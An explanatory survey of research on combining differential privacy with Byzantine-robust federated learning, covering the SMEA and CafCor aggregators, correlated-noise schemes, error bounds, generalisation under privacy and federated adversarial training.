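*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) studies how small an algorithm's error can be if it tolerates f Byzantine workers out of n and also protects each honest worker's records from the server. The server is honest but curious: it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. Each worker holds m records, and all communication between that worker and the server must be (ε, δ)-DP with respect to a change in one record.

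The error is the gap between the final model's average loss on the honest workers' data and the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at least

$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy alone}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{both together}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{robustness alone}} .$$

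G measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another. The robustness term doesn't shrink with more records or weaker privacy, because the server cannot tell a hospital with unusual patients from one that lies about its patients.

The joint term comes from a construction in which the server estimates an average. One honest worker holds a confidential dataset, f workers hold only −1, and the rest hold only +1. The server can't identify the Byzantine workers, so its answer must be close to the average of every possible group of n − f workers. Its answer therefore reveals the confidential dataset's average, with an error at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the algorithm's own error. Privacy requires any estimate of that average to have an error of at least about 1/(ε²m²), so the algorithm's own error must be at least about (f + 1)/(n − f) times that amount.

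Allouah and colleagues also give an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose error matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. Each honest worker clips the gradient of each of its records, averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise. It sends the server a running average of its noisy gradients, which smooths out some of the noise. The server combines the workers' updates with a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of n − f workers, SMEA computes the variance of their updates in the direction where they vary most. It then averages the updates of the group with the smallest such variance.

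SMEA works better than the median because privacy noise spreads evenly over all directions, while an attack has to push in one direction. In the example with 80 honest workers and 10,000 weights, SMEA's result is guaranteed to stay within about 1.6 of the honest average whatever the attackers send, if the honest updates differ only by noise. A simple attack moved the median by 3.2.

The table shows the size of each term, ignoring constant factors, for n = 100, f = 20, m = 1,000, d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and G = 1.

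| Source of error | With SMEA | With the median |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Privacy and robustness together | 0.00002 | 0.2 |
| Robustness alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the median, the known upper bound on the joint term is larger by a factor of d. With SMEA, the joint term is smaller than the privacy term whenever the model has more parameters than there are Byzantine workers, which is nearly always true. With the best algorithm, the trilemma therefore still exists but is mild, and most of the lost accuracy in earlier work came from the aggregator. But SMEA has to check every group of 80 workers out of 100, which is about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

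The result depends on several assumptions. The matching bounds hold for smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and curve upward in every direction, so the bounds don't cover neural networks. The proof of the privacy term also requires ε to be at most about 0.007 in this example, although the algorithm's guarantee extends to much larger values. All gradients must have a known maximum length, which isn't true even for simple quadratic losses. Islamov and colleagues removed this last assumption for an algorithm that combines local DP noise, clipping and robust aggregation, and tested the algorithm on MNIST.

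A trusted server can turn robust estimators into private ones with little loss. It can filter the workers' updates before adding noise. Without a trusted server, the workers add noise before the server filters their updates, which creates the conflict between privacy and robustness.

### Noise that cancels between workers

Workers can also hide their updates from the server with noise that cancels out when the server adds them. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, assume that every pair of workers shares a secret random seed. If hospitals A and B both draw 5 from their seed, A adds 5 to its update and B subtracts 5. The server cannot read either update, but the sum is unaffected. Each hospital also adds a little independent noise so that the final model is private too.

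Byzantine workers make correlated noise harder to use in two ways. They can give the seeds they share with honest workers to the server, which can then remove part of the honest workers' noise. And if the server filters out one worker's update as suspicious, the matching noise in other workers' updates no longer cancels. CafCor handles both problems. Its filter repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of the updates that contribute most to that variance. The filter is fast enough to use, unlike SMEA.

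With a trusted server, requiring both differential privacy and robustness to malicious workers adds almost no error beyond what each requires alone. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues prove this for strongly convex losses, with nearly matching upper and lower bounds, in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (November 2026). Their server aggregates updates with the trimmed mean, then adds noise. Changing one worker's update moves the trimmed mean by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of workers, so a little noise is enough for privacy. The median can move much further when one update changes, and it did not reach useful accuracy in their private experiments.

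The next table compares the error due to privacy for 100 workers under user-level DP. It gives each error as a multiple of d/(n²ε²), the error with a trusted server and no Byzantine workers. The figures leave out constants, the error from differences between workers, and terms that are small when the model has more parameters than there are workers.

| Setting | Error | f = 1 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
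| Local DP, CafCor's filter | d/(nε²) | 100 | 100 |
| Shared seeds, trimmed mean | fd/(nε²) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Shared seeds, CafCor's filter | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 2 | 11 |
| Trusted server, trimmed mean | (1 + f/n)d/(n²ε²) | 1.01 | 1.1 |

Shared seeds recover most of the benefit of a trusted server when there are few Byzantine workers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 workers, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% and 72% accuracy, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training under local DP struggled to exceed 30%. However, the privacy budgets in these runs were ε = 27.8 and ε = 39.6. Even at the smaller budget, the factor e^ε is more than a trillion, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The experiments support the comparison between methods, but don't show that CafCor is accurate with strong privacy.

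### Strong privacy and generalisation

The trilemma concerns the loss on the workers' training data. A model's loss on new data is its training loss plus its generalisation error. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (July 2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, found that privacy and robustness conflict in their effect on this error only when privacy is weak.

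Their argument uses stability, the most that changing one training record can change the expected loss on any input. A stable algorithm has a small generalisation error because no single record matters much to it. DP limits that change, as the bound by He and colleagues shows for a loss between 0 and 1. The limit falls to zero as privacy gets stronger, whatever the Byzantine workers do. Under weak privacy it allows almost any change, which leaves room for an attack in two phases:

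1. The Byzantine workers watch the honest workers' noisy gradients and use membership inference to look for one particular record, such as Alice's.
2. If they conclude that it is in the data, they push the model in a harmful direction, and keep the push small enough that SMEA mistakes it for privacy noise.

If Alice's presence determines whether the attack happens, her single record can have a large effect on the model. More privacy noise makes it easier for attackers to hide malicious updates, but harder for them to detect Alice's presence.

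Suppose the attackers accept a 5% rate of false alarms. If Alice's record shifts what they observe by four standard deviations of the noise, they detect her about 99% of the time. Doubling the noise reduces the shift to two standard deviations and the detection rate to 64%, but it also hides a push twice as large, so the possible damage grows. With much more noise, the attackers detect her only slightly more often than they raise false alarms, 7.4% of the time at a shift of 0.2 standard deviations and 6.1% at 0.1. The damage from a successful push is also limited because the loss is bounded. Generalisation error therefore rises with the noise at first and later falls.

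Experiments with seven workers, one of them Byzantine, showed this rise and fall for logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern less clearly. Individual runs varied a lot, so the pattern appears only in averages over many runs. The theory of the weak regime covers only one algorithm, SAFE-DSHB without the running average, and its upper bounds assume convex losses.

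A model can have a small generalisation error and still be bad. If its weights are almost pure noise, it does equally badly on training data and new data, so its generalisation error is close to zero. The training loss still gets worse as privacy gets stronger, as the trilemma requires. Boudou and colleagues also say practical privacy budgets usually fall in the weak regime, where the conflict remains.

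### Changed test inputs

Robust aggregation limits the effect of malicious updates during training. It does not protect against an attacker who alters a scan shown to the trained model, since a federated model trained only by honest hospitals is as easy to fool as any other model with ordinary training. In federated adversarial training, each participant makes adversarial versions of its own images and trains on them. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) reports that this gives very low clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that accuracy falls further when participants hold different kinds of images.

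Most federated adversarial training assumes that every participant is honest. *Lorica* (2025) allows for the possibility that some participants, called Byzantine workers, upload arbitrary updates, but it does not offer differential privacy. As of December 2026, no published method appears to combine privacy from the server, resistance to Byzantine workers and robustness to adversarial examples.

The privacy accounting would allow a hospital to train adversarially. As in DP-SGD on a single machine, the record-level ε stays the same if the hospital computes each scan's adversarial perturbation separately. Under user-level DP, the hospital could also train against one perturbation computed from its whole batch, which would break record-level accounting. User-level DP permits this because its guarantee already treats all of the hospital's scans as a single unit.

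Accuracy is the harder problem because adversarial training needs larger networks, and both the privacy noise and the room for malicious updates grow with the number of weights. The convergence proofs also assume a smooth loss, but the worst-case loss in adversarial training is generally not smooth. A Byzantine worker could also try to weaken only the model's resistance to adversarial examples, for instance by sending ordinary gradients in place of adversarial ones. Clean accuracy might then stay the same or improve, so a server that monitors only clean accuracy would not detect the attack.
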